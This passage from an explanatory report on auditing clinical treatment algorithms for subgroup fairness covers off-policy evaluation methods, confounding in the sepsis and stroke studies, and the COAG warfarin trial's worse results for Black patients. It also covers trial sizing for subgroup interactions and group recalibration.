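where q(X, t) is the predicted outcome for a patient in state X given treatment t. This uses every record, but the predictions may be wrong for a minority subgroup. Suppose that the outcome model learned mostly from majority patients and predicts 60% survival for untreated severe cases, when the true figure in the minority is 50%. It would put the value of treating no one at 75%, five points too high.

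The doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It starts from the outcome model and uses weighting to correct the model's errors:

V = Σ [q(X, π(X)) + w × (Y − q(X, T))] ÷ n,

where T is the treatment that the patient received. In the example, the outcome model predicts 24 survivors among the 40 untreated severe patients, but only 20 survived. Each of these patients has a weight of 5, so the shortfall of four counts as 20 in 400, and the estimate falls from 75% to the correct 70%.

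In large samples, the combined estimate is accurate if either the treatment probabilities or the outcome model is right. For a minority subgroup, both could easily be wrong at once, because developers often fit both to all patients' records. If the pooled probability of going untreated were 10% for severe cases instead of the minority's true 20%, each weight would be 10 and the estimate would drop to 65%. The auditor should therefore check both models within the subgroup by comparing predicted with actual treatment rates and outcomes.

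### Patients whose care matched the recommendation

A simpler and very common check compares outcomes between patients whose care matched the model's recommendation and patients whose care did not. In the example, 75% of the 320 patients in the first group survived, compared with 72.5% of the 80 in the second. This looks like mild support for the model.

This check can be badly misleading, however. For a policy of treating no one, the patients whose care matched the policy are the untreated ones, and 82% of them survived, compared with 67% of treated patients. This policy is the worst of the four, but it would appear to have a 15-point advantage because clinicians left the healthier patients untreated.

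Splitting the comparison by severity shows a difference that the overall figures hid. Among severe cases, 60% of patients whose care matched the model's recommendation survived, compared with 50% of the others. Among mild cases, the figures are 90% and 95%. The model's recommendation appears to be right for severe patients, but its recommendation to withhold the drug from mild ones appears to be wrong. An auditor can make this comparison for each group using only a table of counts, as long as severity is well recorded and each cell contains enough patients.

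### How small groups strain the estimate

Weighting makes a few patients stand for many, so the number of records overstates the amount of information. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² ÷ Σw².

Suppose ten patients in a subgroup received the recommended treatment, and each had a probability of 0.1 of receiving it. Every weight is 10, and the effective sample size is 100² ÷ 1,000 = 10. If one of them had a probability of 0.01 instead, that patient's weight would be 100, more than half of the total, and the effective sample size would fall to 190² ÷ 10,900, or about 3.3.

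Treatments are hard to compare using patient records when there is little overlap, meaning that few similar patients received each treatment. The problem tends to be worse in a minority subgroup because it has fewer patients, and worse still if clinicians rarely gave those patients the treatment the model recommends. A new recommendation for the group may correct a long-standing mistake, but the records will contain hardly any patients on whom to test it.

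Even with good overlap, estimates from small groups are very uncertain. In the 400-patient example, treating everyone is 7.5 points better than treating no one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 17 points. In a majority group nine times as large with the same rates, the interval would run from about 4 to 11 points.

Matching records become rarer when care involves repeated decisions, because the probabilities multiply. If a patient's care has a 50% chance of matching the policy at each of ten decisions, only about one record in 1,000 will match throughout. Researchers often use fitted Q-evaluation, which extends the outcome model to a series of decisions by estimating the value of the last one first and working backwards. It avoids extreme weights, but it fills the gaps in a small group's records with predictions that may be based mainly on other patients' data.

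Auditors usually either cap extreme weights or exclude everyone with a very high or low probability of treatment. Capping steadies the estimate but undercounts patients whose treatment was unusual. Excluding patients means the result applies only to those who remain. If exclusion removes 10% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the comparison covers 90% of the majority but only 50% of the minority. Auditors should report the share excluded and the effective sample size next to every subgroup's result.

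### Severity mistaken for benefit

Adjusting for severity works only as well as the data describe how sick patients were. Liu and colleagues found that their sepsis treatment policy was biased against aggressive treatment. If a model groups patients into the same state even though they respond differently to treatment, the healthier ones have usually had less treatment and better outcomes, so less treatment looks better. To reduce the bias, the researchers redefined the states so that patients in each were more alike.

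Comparing policies helped expose how weak the estimates were. The researchers also estimated the value of a policy of never giving vasopressors and always giving the smallest amount of fluid, and it didn't differ significantly from the estimate for the clinicians' care. Patients in septic shock would be very unlikely to do as well without vasopressors. The learned policy scored highest, but it was bound to do well because the researchers had built it to maximise the same scores.

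*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) provides a much larger example. It examined policies for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a Korean registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018. The six treatment options combined clot-preventing drugs with or without a statin. The outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6, where 6 is death.

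The learned policy seemed to outperform doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) in a standard evaluation with an added penalty for getting worse in the first 72 hours. A one-point change in disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so the apparent gain was only about 0.06 of a point per patient. Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and early deterioration from their condition at admission, and subtracted these predictions from what happened. The gain shrank to 0.0025, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.007. When the outcome was disability after one year, the same adjustment turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

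Subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's condition at admission shouldn't change the comparison between two policies, because both apply to the same patients. If the result does change, the first estimate of the policy's effect probably included differences in how ill patients were. The subtraction is therefore a useful test for any audit of this kind, and it can be repeated in each subgroup. Rhee estimates that the procedure could also hide up to 27% of a real treatment effect, which is too little to explain the drop.

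The adjusted figures are not very trustworthy either, whether they favor the policy or the doctors, because changing the definition of the outcome can switch them from clearly positive to clearly negative. When Rhee subtracted the prediction from disability but not from early deterioration, the policy came out significantly worse than doctors, at −0.0065.

Two common safeguards would have missed the problem. One is the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Here it was 18.37, which looks very reassuring, but the factor responsible was severity, which was recorded in the data. The other is to trust the value that the learning algorithm assigns to its own policy. Across about 450 training runs, those values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

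Weighting was not a workable alternative because it reduced the 44,894 patients to an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%. One patient's weight reached 980 trillion. A subgroup with 5% of the patients and a proportional share of the effective sample would have had an effective sample size of about five.

### Statins by sex and age

Rhee also estimated how statins affected disability in groups defined by sex and age, by fitting one outcome model to patients who left hospital with a statin and another to those who left without one. A negative estimate means less disability with a statin.

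| Group | Patients | Given a statin | Estimated effect (points of disability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 11,882 | 92.0% | +0.023 |
| Men 65–74 | 7,511 | 91.6% | −0.066 |
| Men 75 and over | 7,824 | 89.5% | +0.009 |
| Women under 65 | 4,764 | 89.7% | +0.014 |
| Women 65–74 | 4,191 | 90.3% | −0.072 |
| Women 75 and over | 8,802 | 87.5% | +0.014 |

Taken at face value, the results show that statins help people aged 65 to 74 and slightly harm everyone younger or older. All six results are statistically significant, and the interval for women aged 65 to 74 is narrow, from −0.080 to −0.064. The pattern has no obvious medical explanation, and Rhee attributes it to extrapolation.

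Only 22% of patients were in the strict overlap region, where the estimated chance of receiving a statin was between 10% and 90%. For the other 78% it was above 90%, so the records contain few similar patients who did not receive one. The estimate for women aged 65 to 74 depends on about 400 women who had no statin. The narrow intervals seem to reflect variation in the model's predictions among thousands of patients, and they can't account for errors in the predictions themselves. In a separate analysis in the paper, which used the same kind of model and the same patients, the estimated overall benefit of statins was about 0.21 points before adjustment, compared with 0.006 in the subgroup analysis.

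Rhee calls the subgroup figures "descriptive rather than causal" and warns against reading them as demographic disparities. But the paper also reports no evidence of bias against any demographic group. The overlap was so small that the analysis could hardly have detected bias, so it would be more accurate to say that there were too few patients to tell.

### Care management for Medicaid patients

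Two studies from September 2025 report subgroup values for care coordination decisions at Waymark, an American company that serves people insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Waymark's staff decide whom to contact, how, and whether to refer them to other services. Both studies count emergency visits, hospital admissions and similar events as negative rewards, so a value closer to zero is better.

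*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used records of 168,126 patients and 2.77 million decisions. Its subgroup figures are the average totals that patients accumulated under past care. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) went further by making doubly robust estimates of the value of a recommended policy, but its groups were much smaller.

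| Group | Observed under past care (95% interval) | Number | Estimated under the recommended policy (95% interval) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.150 (−0.154 to −0.147) | 51,925 | −0.123 (−0.153 to −0.095) | 430 |
| White | −0.177 (−0.179 to −0.174) | 91,546 | −0.127 (−0.151 to −0.107) | 713 |
| Asian | −0.199 (−0.206 to −0.192) | 12,843 | −0.156 (−0.224 to −0.103) | 99 |
| Hispanic | −0.206 (−0.212 to −0.199) | 17,046 | −0.199 (−0.273 to −0.130) | 111 |
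| Other | −0.218 (−0.221 to −0.216) | 93,105 | −0.206 (−0.235 to −0.180) | 647 |

The difference between the two columns does not show that the policy would help every group, because the figures come from different samples and different analyses. The observed values show that adverse events were unevenly distributed, but they don't measure the policy's effect, because the events occurred while Waymark's staff were making the decisions.

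The observed values have other problems. The researchers counted patients of unknown sex as male, which they call a conservative choice. Men had a value of −0.195 and women −0.184, and counting the unknown patients as male could have created some of that difference or hidden a larger one. The group sizes are also inconsistent, with the two sexes totaling 168,126 and the racial groups and age groups each totaling about 266,000.

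The estimates for the recommended policy are also hard to interpret because a second policy, which imitated past decisions after reweighting the groups, had the same value to three decimal places in each of the five racial groups. Basu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Adverse events were rare, the evaluation used few facts about each patient, and both policies mostly resembled what staff already did. An evaluation this coarse would probably not detect that a policy served Hispanic patients worse, especially with only 111 of them.

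The researchers also tried a more flexible evaluation method, which gave overall values from −4.3 to +4.2. The positive values were impossible because no reward in the data was above zero. Checking that estimates are within the possible range takes a minute and should come before any comparison of groups.

### Ranking subgroups by estimated benefit

Hospitals with limited capacity may want to know which groups would benefit most from an intervention. In *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (July 2026), Acharya and Yener tested several ways of ranking subgroups when the estimates are uncertain. They used two public health datasets and asked, for example, how common diabetes would be if some people with obesity were not obese. These are hypothetical changes in people's condition, not treatments a doctor could prescribe.

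The researchers formed clusters of similar people in one part of the data, ranked the clusters by estimated benefit, and selected 70% of those eligible for the intervention. They kept this ranking unchanged and estimated the policy's value on held-out people. For this they used a doubly robust formula, restricted to people whose probability of being in the unhealthy state was between 5% and 95%. They also estimated the value of intervening for no one and for everyone eligible.

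They compared two safeguards against choosing a cluster by luck. One admits a cluster only if a cautious lower limit on its average benefit is above zero. The other pools the clusters' estimates and admits a cluster if the probability of benefit is at least 90%. For high blood glucose, the lower limit rejected every cluster, which left the estimated share of people without diabetes at 65%. Pooling rejected none, and the estimated share was 73% to 74%.

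Neither safeguard is well suited to a small minority. The lower limit includes a penalty that is larger for smaller clusters. With four clusters and a 5% allowance for error, a cluster of 50 eligible people would need an average benefit of more than 48 percentage points to be admitted, even if the estimated benefit were identical for everyone in it. For 500 people, the penalty is about five points. Pooling can instead admit a small group based largely on other people's results.

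The ranking can also leave out small groups that seem to benefit. Acharya and Yener ranked clusters by average benefit multiplied by the number of eligible people. In an experiment on smoking history and sleep problems, clusters with a high rate of epilepsy had positive estimated effects but were too small to be selected. Ranking by total benefit can be a reasonable way to use a limited budget, but a group left off the list may still benefit from the intervention, so an audit should also report the average benefit per person.

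None of the differences between the clustering methods was statistically significant. Yet policies with similar values could select different people. In the smoking experiment, two methods that each selected 70% of eligible people had about 67% of their selections in common, no more than two random selections would share. As with the predictive multiplicity described earlier, a person's care could depend on an arbitrary choice of method.

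### The share of each group given its best treatment

An earlier approach measured how often a policy chooses the right treatment in each group. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (2019, first released in 2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues called a policy accurate for a patient if it picked the treatment with the best outcome for that patient. They measured unfairness as the difference in accuracy between two groups. They also reported regret, the difference in value between the best possible policy and the one being tested.

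The researchers needed data in which the best treatment was known, so they took real records from a programme for premature babies and simulated the outcomes of each treatment. A standard neural network that predicted outcomes had an accuracy gap of 4.2 percentage points between babies of White and non-White mothers. A model that treated race as a possible influence on both past treatment and outcome had a gap of about 3 points, and regret fell from 0.37 to 0.19. When the researchers removed the two most informative facts about each baby, the gaps grew to 6.2 and about 4.7 points.

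The measure is easy to explain to patients, and the experiment demonstrates well that missing information can widen a gap. But auditors can't calculate the measure from ordinary records, and it counts all wrong choices equally, whether the patient loses a day of recovery or dies. Auditors can at least estimate policy value, which also accounts for the size of the harm.

### When records can raise an alarm and when they can't clear a model

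Records are enough to raise an alarm if the model's estimated value in a group is clearly below that of current care or a simple alternative, the effective sample size is reasonable, and the result holds when the auditor measures severity differently. The alarm could still be false, but the first response is to investigate or to suspend the recommendation for that group, which is usually less harmful than leaving a bad policy in place. Lack of overlap can also be a warning. If a model often recommends a treatment that clinicians almost never gave to similar patients in the group, someone should ask why without waiting for outcomes.

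*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) uses a pilot of a language model health coach to estimate the value of always using tools such as web search. This policy had the best average of the four compared on the paper's combined measure. But for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, it scored worse than never using tools, both on how well the system performed and on satisfaction. The pilot had only seven users in four subgroups, so one or two people could account for this result. That is too little evidence for a conclusion about such users, but enough reason to examine them in the next study.

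Clearing a model is much harder, because every method described here assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can confirm this, and that a larger sample doesn't remove the error if the assumption is false. In the 400-patient example, suppose clinicians withheld the drug from ten of the 40 untreated severe patients because they were already dying, and nobody recorded the reason. Excluding those ten, 20 of the 30 remaining untreated severe patients survived (67%), compared with 60% of treated ones. The drug's ten-point advantage in severe cases becomes a seven-point disadvantage.

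A finding is more credible if only an implausibly strong hidden factor could overturn it, but that was also true of the apparent gain in the stroke study. Records also can't show that a model serves a minority group equally well if the group's outcomes are unreliable, for example because undertesting leaves illness unrecorded. Learning one group's treatment rule and applying it to another, as in the sepsis study described earlier, shows whether care differed but not which care worked. Only randomised evidence removes the doubt about why patients received the treatment they did.

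Until such evidence exists, a hospital can limit the model to patients for whom the records are informative. Gutman and colleagues let their system defer, giving no recommendation, when the plausible range for a treatment's effect includes both benefit and harm. This range will usually be wider for a minority subgroup, so the system may defer more often for its members. That protects them from unsupported advice but also gives them less of any benefit from the model. The hospital should count deferrals by group and check what care those patients receive instead.

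## Testing a treatment algorithm by subgroup in randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to get an algorithm's recommendation or not. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, both overall and within each subgroup. If a minority subgroup does worse with the algorithm than without it, and the difference is too large to be chance, the algorithm is the cause. For example, one trial of warfarin dosing enrolled enough Black patients to find an effect that didn't show in the overall result.

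### The drug and the two algorithms

Warfarin slows clotting by blocking an enzyme that recycles vitamin K. Doctors track its effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), a standardised measure of how long blood takes to clot. A healthy person's INR is about 1, and most patients on warfarin need one between 2 and 3. They risk a clot below that range and bleeding above it. The right dose can be anywhere from 1 to 20 mg a day, and finding it can take weeks or months, according to *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guideline for Pharmacogenetics-Guided Warfarin Dosing* (Johnson, Caudle and colleagues, 2017).

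The two genes that most affect the warfarin dose a person needs are VKORC1, which encodes the enzyme that warfarin blocks, and CYP2C9, which encodes the enzyme that breaks warfarin down. People with variant 2 or 3 of CYP2C9 break the drug down slowly and need less of it.

Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013), in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, tested whether knowing a patient's genes improves the starting dose. Their COAG trial (Clarification of Optimal Anticoagulation through Genetics) randomised 1,015 patients at 18 American centres to one of two algorithms. The inputs to the clinical algorithm included age, body size, race, smoking and other medicines. The genotype-guided algorithm also used VKORC1 and the two CYP2C9 variants. Each algorithm set the dose for the first five days, and staff then adjusted it by the same rules in both arms. The pills came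 in capsules, so neither patients nor clinicians knew the dose for four weeks. The main outcome was the percentage of time from day 4 or 5 to day 28 that a patient's INR was in range.

### An average of zero

Sixty patients withdrew before they had usable INR data, which left 955.

| Patients | Number | Time in range, genotype-guided | Time in range, clinical | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
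|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 955 | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Black | 255 | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 (−15.0 to −2.0) |
| All others | 700 | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 (−1.0 to 6.6) |

Black patients made up about 27% of the total, and the two subgroup effects almost exactly cancel:

0.27 × (−8.3) + 0.73 × 2.8 = −0.2.

The loss for Black patients amounts to about two days out of 24. They also took longer to reach the target range with the genotype-guided algorithm, and were more likely to have an INR above it. Black patients spent 2.6 points less time in range than other patients with the clinical algorithm, and 13.6 points less with the genotype-guided one. Most of the 13.6-point gap therefore comes from the choice of algorithm, which can't be inferred from that gap alone.

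Time in range is only a proxy for outcomes that matter to patients, such as bleeding and clots. Kimmel and colleagues found no significant overall difference in either, but the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about them. It showed that the genotype-guided algorithm controlled Black patients' clotting less well, but it did not show that more of them bled.

The average also depends on who enrolled. With the same subgroup effects, a trial with 5% Black patients would have an expected benefit of 2.2 points, and a trial with 50% would have an expected loss of 2.8 points.

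In *Statistical design of personalized medicine interventions*, the trial's statisticians, French, Joo and colleagues (2010), assumed that 40% of patients would have exactly one of the tested variants and would gain nothing, because both algorithms would give them nearly the same dose. They assumed the other 60% would gain about nine points, and based the trial's size on the expected overall gain of 5.5 points. Their design allowed for a group that gained nothing, but not for one that did worse. When the trial was run, the effect did not differ significantly by number of variants (p = 0.21), but it did differ by race (p = 0.003).

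### How genetic information made doses worse

Both algorithms included race, but only as Black or not Black. Adding group membership to a model can correct a group's average dose, but it doesn't help the model distinguish between two Black patients who need different doses for genetic reasons.

According to Johnson and colleagues, 45–50% of people who report African ancestry carry CYP2C9 variant 5, 6, 8 or 11, or the nearby variant rs12777823. COAG tested for none of these. The clinical algorithm didn't use them either, so leaving them out explains why genetic testing didn't help Black patients, but not why it made their doses worse.

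The likely reason is that the genotype-guided algorithm gives a higher dose to patients who have neither variant 2 nor variant 3. White patients with that result usually break warfarin down at the normal rate, but Black patients may have other relevant variants that the laboratory didn't test for. In African Americans, one copy of the rs12777823 variant lowers the required dose by about 7 mg a week. An algorithm that doesn't account for this variant might recommend 42 mg a week for a carrier who needs 35 mg, which is 20% too much.

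The dose predictions fit this explanation. Among Black patients, the predicted dose was within 1 mg a day of the stable dose for 38% with the genotype-guided algorithm and 48% with the clinical one. Among other patients, the figures were 57% and 39%. Yet across all patients, the genotype-guided algorithm was about as accurate as Kimmel and colleagues had expected from earlier studies, so an audit of its overall accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

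The explanation is partly an inference, because the trial did not test for the missing variants. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* cites later work in which ignoring these variants led to significant overdosing in Black patients. The list of relevant variants may also be incomplete. *Local ancestry-informed GWAS of warfarin dose requirement in African Americans* (2025), a search across the genomes of 340 people, points to a variant that affects a related gene, CYP2C19.

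COAG's algorithm, like most others, left out CYP2C9 variants other than \*2 and \*3. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed (2022), in *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, examined 100 genetic dosing algorithms developed with at least 5% Black participants, and only 36 used any of these other variants.

### Whether the difference could be chance

Kimmel and colleagues warn that the difference between Black and other patients could be due to chance, but they take it seriously because they had planned the comparison and expected a difference. The trial plan, published three years before the results, supports their account. In it, French and colleagues named race as a subgroup and noted that the dosing algorithms were less accurate in African Americans.

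Testing several subgroup differences also raises the chance of a false positive. The trial tested whether the effect differed by race, sex, number of variants, and how far the two algorithms disagreed about the dose. With a Bonferroni correction for these four tests, the p-value for race would be 0.012, which is still fairly strong evidence of a difference. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the interval for Black patients ranges from a loss of 2 points to a loss of 15.

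### Two trials with few Black patients

Two other large trials found that genotype-guided dosing helped. EU-PACT (European Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy) took place in the United Kingdom and Sweden. Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues reported its results in *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin*, in the same year as COAG's. GIFT (Genetics Informatics Trial) enrolled Americans aged 65 or over who were having a hip or knee replaced. The numbers of Black patients come from Asiimwe and Pirmohamed's review.

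| Trial | Patients randomised | Black patients | Comparison | Effect on time in range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAG | 1,015 | 275 (27%) | Clinical algorithm | −0.2 |
| EU-PACT | 455 | 5 (1%) | Fixed starting doses | +7.1 |
| GIFT | 1,650 | 106 (6%) | Clinical algorithm | +3.4 |

Race may not explain the whole difference between the COAG and EU-PACT results, because the trials' comparison arms also differed. *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress* explains that EU-PACT's control patients followed a fixed three-day schedule. A genotype-guided algorithm also uses clinical facts such as age, so it could beat a fixed schedule even if the genetic information added nothing. EU-PACT also measured time in range over 12 weeks instead of four. If race were the only difference between the trials, COAG's non-Black patients should have gained about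 seven percentage points of time in range from genotype-guided dosing, but they gained 2.8, with an upper confidence limit of 6.6.

GIFT is a fairer comparison because its control arm also used a clinical algorithm. Genotype-guided dosing raised time in range by 3.7 points among patients who were not Black, close to COAG's figure for the same group. Among all patients, 10.8% of those dosed by genotype died or had major bleeding, an INR of 4 or more, or a clot in a vein, compared with 14.7% of the control arm. The genetic information therefore probably helps most patients a little.

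GIFT doesn't show whether the algorithm helps or harms Black patients. It did not test for the African variants either, so the same problem could have arisen. The published averages imply an effect of roughly −1 point among the 102 Black patients in the analysis, plus or minus about ten points. That range includes both the loss in COAG and the gain among GIFT's other patients.

Asiimwe and Pirmohamed counted 10,046 participants in 29 trials of genotype-guided warfarin dosing up to July 2021. Only 416 (4.1%) were Black, and 275 of them were in the COAG trial. Without COAG, the evidence would have favoured genotype-guided dosing, with almost no sign that it might not suit Black patients.

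### What dosing guidance now advises

The 2017 warfarin guideline by Johnson and colleagues gives different advice by ancestry. For patients without African ancestry, it strongly recommends using a dosing algorithm that includes genetic results, if these are available. For patients with African ancestry, it recommends ignoring the genetic results unless the laboratory also tested for CYP2C9 variants 5, 6, 8 and 11. If it did, the guideline recommends using the algorithm and then cutting the dose by 15–30% for patients who carry one of those variants. It also recommends a 10–25% cut for African Americans with the rs12777823 variant. The guideline grades this advice as moderate. Warfarin was not among the guidelines in progress that CPIC (2026) discussed in February, so no update seems to be close.

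Other guidance does not make this distinction. The dosing table in the 2017 American drug label, reproduced in Medical Genetics Summaries' *Warfarin Therapy and VKORC1 and CYP Genotype*, uses only VKORC1 and variants 2 and 3 of CYP2C9. It gives 5–7 mg a day for a patient with none of the tested variants, whatever other variants the patient carries. Laboratories may also continue to leave out rs12777823, which the Association for Molecular Pathology placed in the second tier of its July 2025 testing list.

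The guideline's solution has weaker support than its warning. *Warfarin*, an article published after GIFT, notes that researchers had designed algorithms for African American patients but had not tested them in trials. Ancestry also only roughly predicts which variants someone carries. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* suggests that ignoring genetic results could lead to overdoses in some Black patients in Latin America and in Latino communities in the United States, perhaps because they have less African ancestry on average than COAG's Black patients. The samples were small, but the result is a reason to check a rule from one Black population before applying it to another.

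### Comparing effects, not p-values

In COAG, the p-value was 0.01 for Black patients and 0.15 for the others. Comparing two such values doesn't show that an algorithm affects one group but not the other, though readers often conclude that it does. If an algorithm raised time in range by five points in both groups, and the estimates were as precise as COAG's, the p-value would be about 0.01 for the 700 other patients and 0.13 for the 255 Black patients. A reader comparing these values would wrongly conclude that the algorithm worked only for the majority.

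The right test is of the interaction, the difference between the two effects:

interaction = effect in the minority − effect in the majority

standard error = √(SE_minority² + SE_majority²).

For COAG, the interaction is −8.3 − 2.8 = −11.1 points. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 3.3 and 1.9, which combine to 3.8. The 95% interval for the interaction is therefore about −19 to −4, which excludes zero.

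An interaction test checks whether an algorithm's effect differs between groups, so it can't replace the subgroup estimates. The interaction may be significant even when the algorithm helps everyone but helps minority patients less. A trial report should include each group's effect with its confidence interval, and the interaction.

### How many minority patients a trial needs

Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. Suppose that a trial has N patients, that a share p belong to the minority, and that half of each group get the algorithm. If the outcome has a standard deviation of σ in every group, the variance of the estimated effect is 4σ² ÷ N for all patients, 4σ² ÷ (Np) for the minority and 4σ² ÷ (N(1 − p)) for the majority. The variance of a difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances, so

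variance of the interaction = (4σ² ÷ N) × (1/p + 1/(1 − p)).

The last factor is how many times larger the trial must be to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect. It is 4 if the groups are equal in size and rises quickly as the minority shrinks. The table also gives the approximate number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point interaction at the 5% level, assuming a standard deviation of 26 points, as in COAG.

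| Minority share | 1/p + 1/(1 − p) | Patients needed | Minority patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 700 | 350 |
| 27% | 5.1 | 890 | 240 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 1,950 | 195 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 3,690 | 185 |

COAG, with 955 patients, was barely large enough to detect an interaction of the size it found. Significant results from trials with barely enough patients tend to be somewhat too large, so the true loss for Black patients may well be smaller than 8.3 points. A trial of the same size with 5% Black patients would have had about a 30% chance of detecting the interaction. Detecting an interaction half as large takes four times as many patients.

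Because the number of minority patients is the main constraint, recruiting more of them requires far fewer patients overall than enlarging the whole trial. In a population that is 5% minority, a trial of 700 patients split equally between the two groups compares them as precisely as a trial of 3,690 recruited in proportion to the population. The equal split means the trial's overall average no longer describes that population, but researchers can correct this by weighting each group's effect by its share of the population.

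The same arithmetic applies to treatment policies that software learns from records. Black patients made up 10% of those whose records were used to learn the vasopressin rule in the first section. In a trial with that mix, detecting a racial difference in benefit as large as the rule's average benefit would take about 11 times as many patients as detecting the average benefit.

### Planning the subgroup comparison

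COAG's researchers also made design choices that other trials could copy. They named their subgroups before enrolling anyone, and they stratified the randomisation by centre and race, drawing up separate random lists for Black and other patients at each centre. One reason French and colleagues gave was that some centres might recruit few African Americans. If a centre enrols 20 minority patients and assigns each by coin toss, there is about a 12% chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6. Stratified lists prevent this, and COAG ended up with 141 Black patients in one arm and 134 in the other. However, stratifying adds no patients, so it can't make up for recruiting too few.

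A trial can also make a test of one subgroup part of its main analysis. COAG originally split its allowed 5% risk of a false positive into 4% for the comparison of all patients and 1% for the comparison of patients whose two predicted doses differed by at least 1 mg a day. Researchers who suspect that an algorithm serves a minority worse could reserve part of the allowed risk for a test in that minority instead.

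Patients who would get the same treatment either way can't do better or worse because of the algorithm. In COAG, only 392 of the 955 patients had predicted doses that differed enough to be in the trial's subgroup. If a treatment policy agrees with clinicians in 80% of minority cases, its average effect in the minority is a fifth of its effect in the cases where they disagree, and detecting it takes 25 times as many patients. Researchers can avoid this by working out both recommendations before randomisation and enrolling only patients for whom the recommendations differ, as long as they count how many of those patients belong to the minority.

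## Correcting a model that serves a subgroup worse

The right correction depends on why the model does worse. The table matches the causes an auditor may find with the usual remedies.

| Cause | Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Better labels | An outcome closer to the model's purpose | The new label may be biased too |
| Too few of the group's patients | More minority data | New cases with sound labels | The new records repeat old errors |
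| Missing or unreliable inputs | Missing predictors | A fact that staff can collect from everyone | Staff record it less often for the same group |
| Correct ranking but wrong risks | Recalibration by group | Enough events in the group | Chance distorts the correction |
| The same facts imply different risks | Group membership as an input | Reliable records of membership | A social category becomes fixed in care |
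| The illness presents differently | A separate model | Many events in the group | Each model learns from less data |
| Treatment has different benefits or harms | A different threshold | Evidence of that difference | Some patients get treatment that harms them |
| No evidence that the model helps the group | Withholding the model | An acceptable alternative | The group loses any benefit |

### Better labels, more data and missing predictors

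Replacing the label a model predicts can remove most of a bias if the old label measured the wrong thing, as cost did in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. But the new label can also be biased, for instance if it counts only diagnosed conditions.

Developers should fix labels first, because most other remedies treat them as correct. In the earlier undertesting example, recalibrating the model to group B's records would make the average predicted risk for those patients half the true average, and the next audit would not detect the error.

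More minority data helps when the model was trained on too few of the group's patients. Hospitals can pool their records, or developers can recruit patients from the group. Some researchers are trying to generate the missing cases instead. heise online's *DFKI project* describes MedGenAI, a German project that produces artificial images of skin cancer and other skin conditions to make diagnostic models less biased. A generator trained on few images of melanoma on dark skin may not produce realistic ones, so developers still need real photographs to test the result.

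Adding a missing predictor lets a model distinguish patients whose other predictors are the same. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* points out that many clinical algorithms omit income, education, employment, housing and access to care. In the diabetes model described earlier, adding patients' own reports of their illnesses mostly closed the gap for people who struggled to afford care.

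Adding new information to a model can widen the gap between groups if staff collect that information unevenly. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, found that the availability and completeness of family history differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language. A model that starts using family history could therefore improve most for the groups it already serves well.

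### Recalibrating by group

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its output. For each group g, the developer fits

log-odds of new risk = a_g + b_g × log-odds of old risk.

Here a_g raises or lowers everyone's risk, and b_g spreads the risks out or draws them together. The simplest version changes only a_g. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* did this to its lung cancer model separately for each hospital.

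In the first section's calibration example, the model gave everyone a 20% risk although the true rate in the minority was 38%. Setting a_g to 0.9 and b_g to 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which brings the minority's risk to 38%. This recalibration doesn't change how patients within a group are ranked by risk, so it can't help if the model fails to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

Recalibrating a model once for all patients does not replace correcting it for the subgroup it serves worse. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* reports that a uniform adjustment improved overall calibration but widened the differences between groups.

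Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes a comparison of group recalibration with equalised odds, which trains a model to have similar false-positive and false-negative rates in every group. Stanford researchers used data on more than 25,000 people aged 40 to 79, grouped as Black women, White women, Black men and White men, to find out which correction better suited the American statin guidelines of the time. Under those guidelines, doctors were to consider a statin when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was above 7.5%, and more intensive treatment when it was above 20%.

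Group recalibration matched the guidelines better. Among people with a predicted risk of 7.5%, the observed risk was about 7.6% after recalibration and 4% with equalised odds. Among those with a predicted risk of 20%, it was about 20% after recalibration and 44% with equalised odds. Equalised odds made error rates more alike by misstating people's risks, so doctors who followed the guidelines would have prescribed statins to some people who didn't need them and missed others who did.

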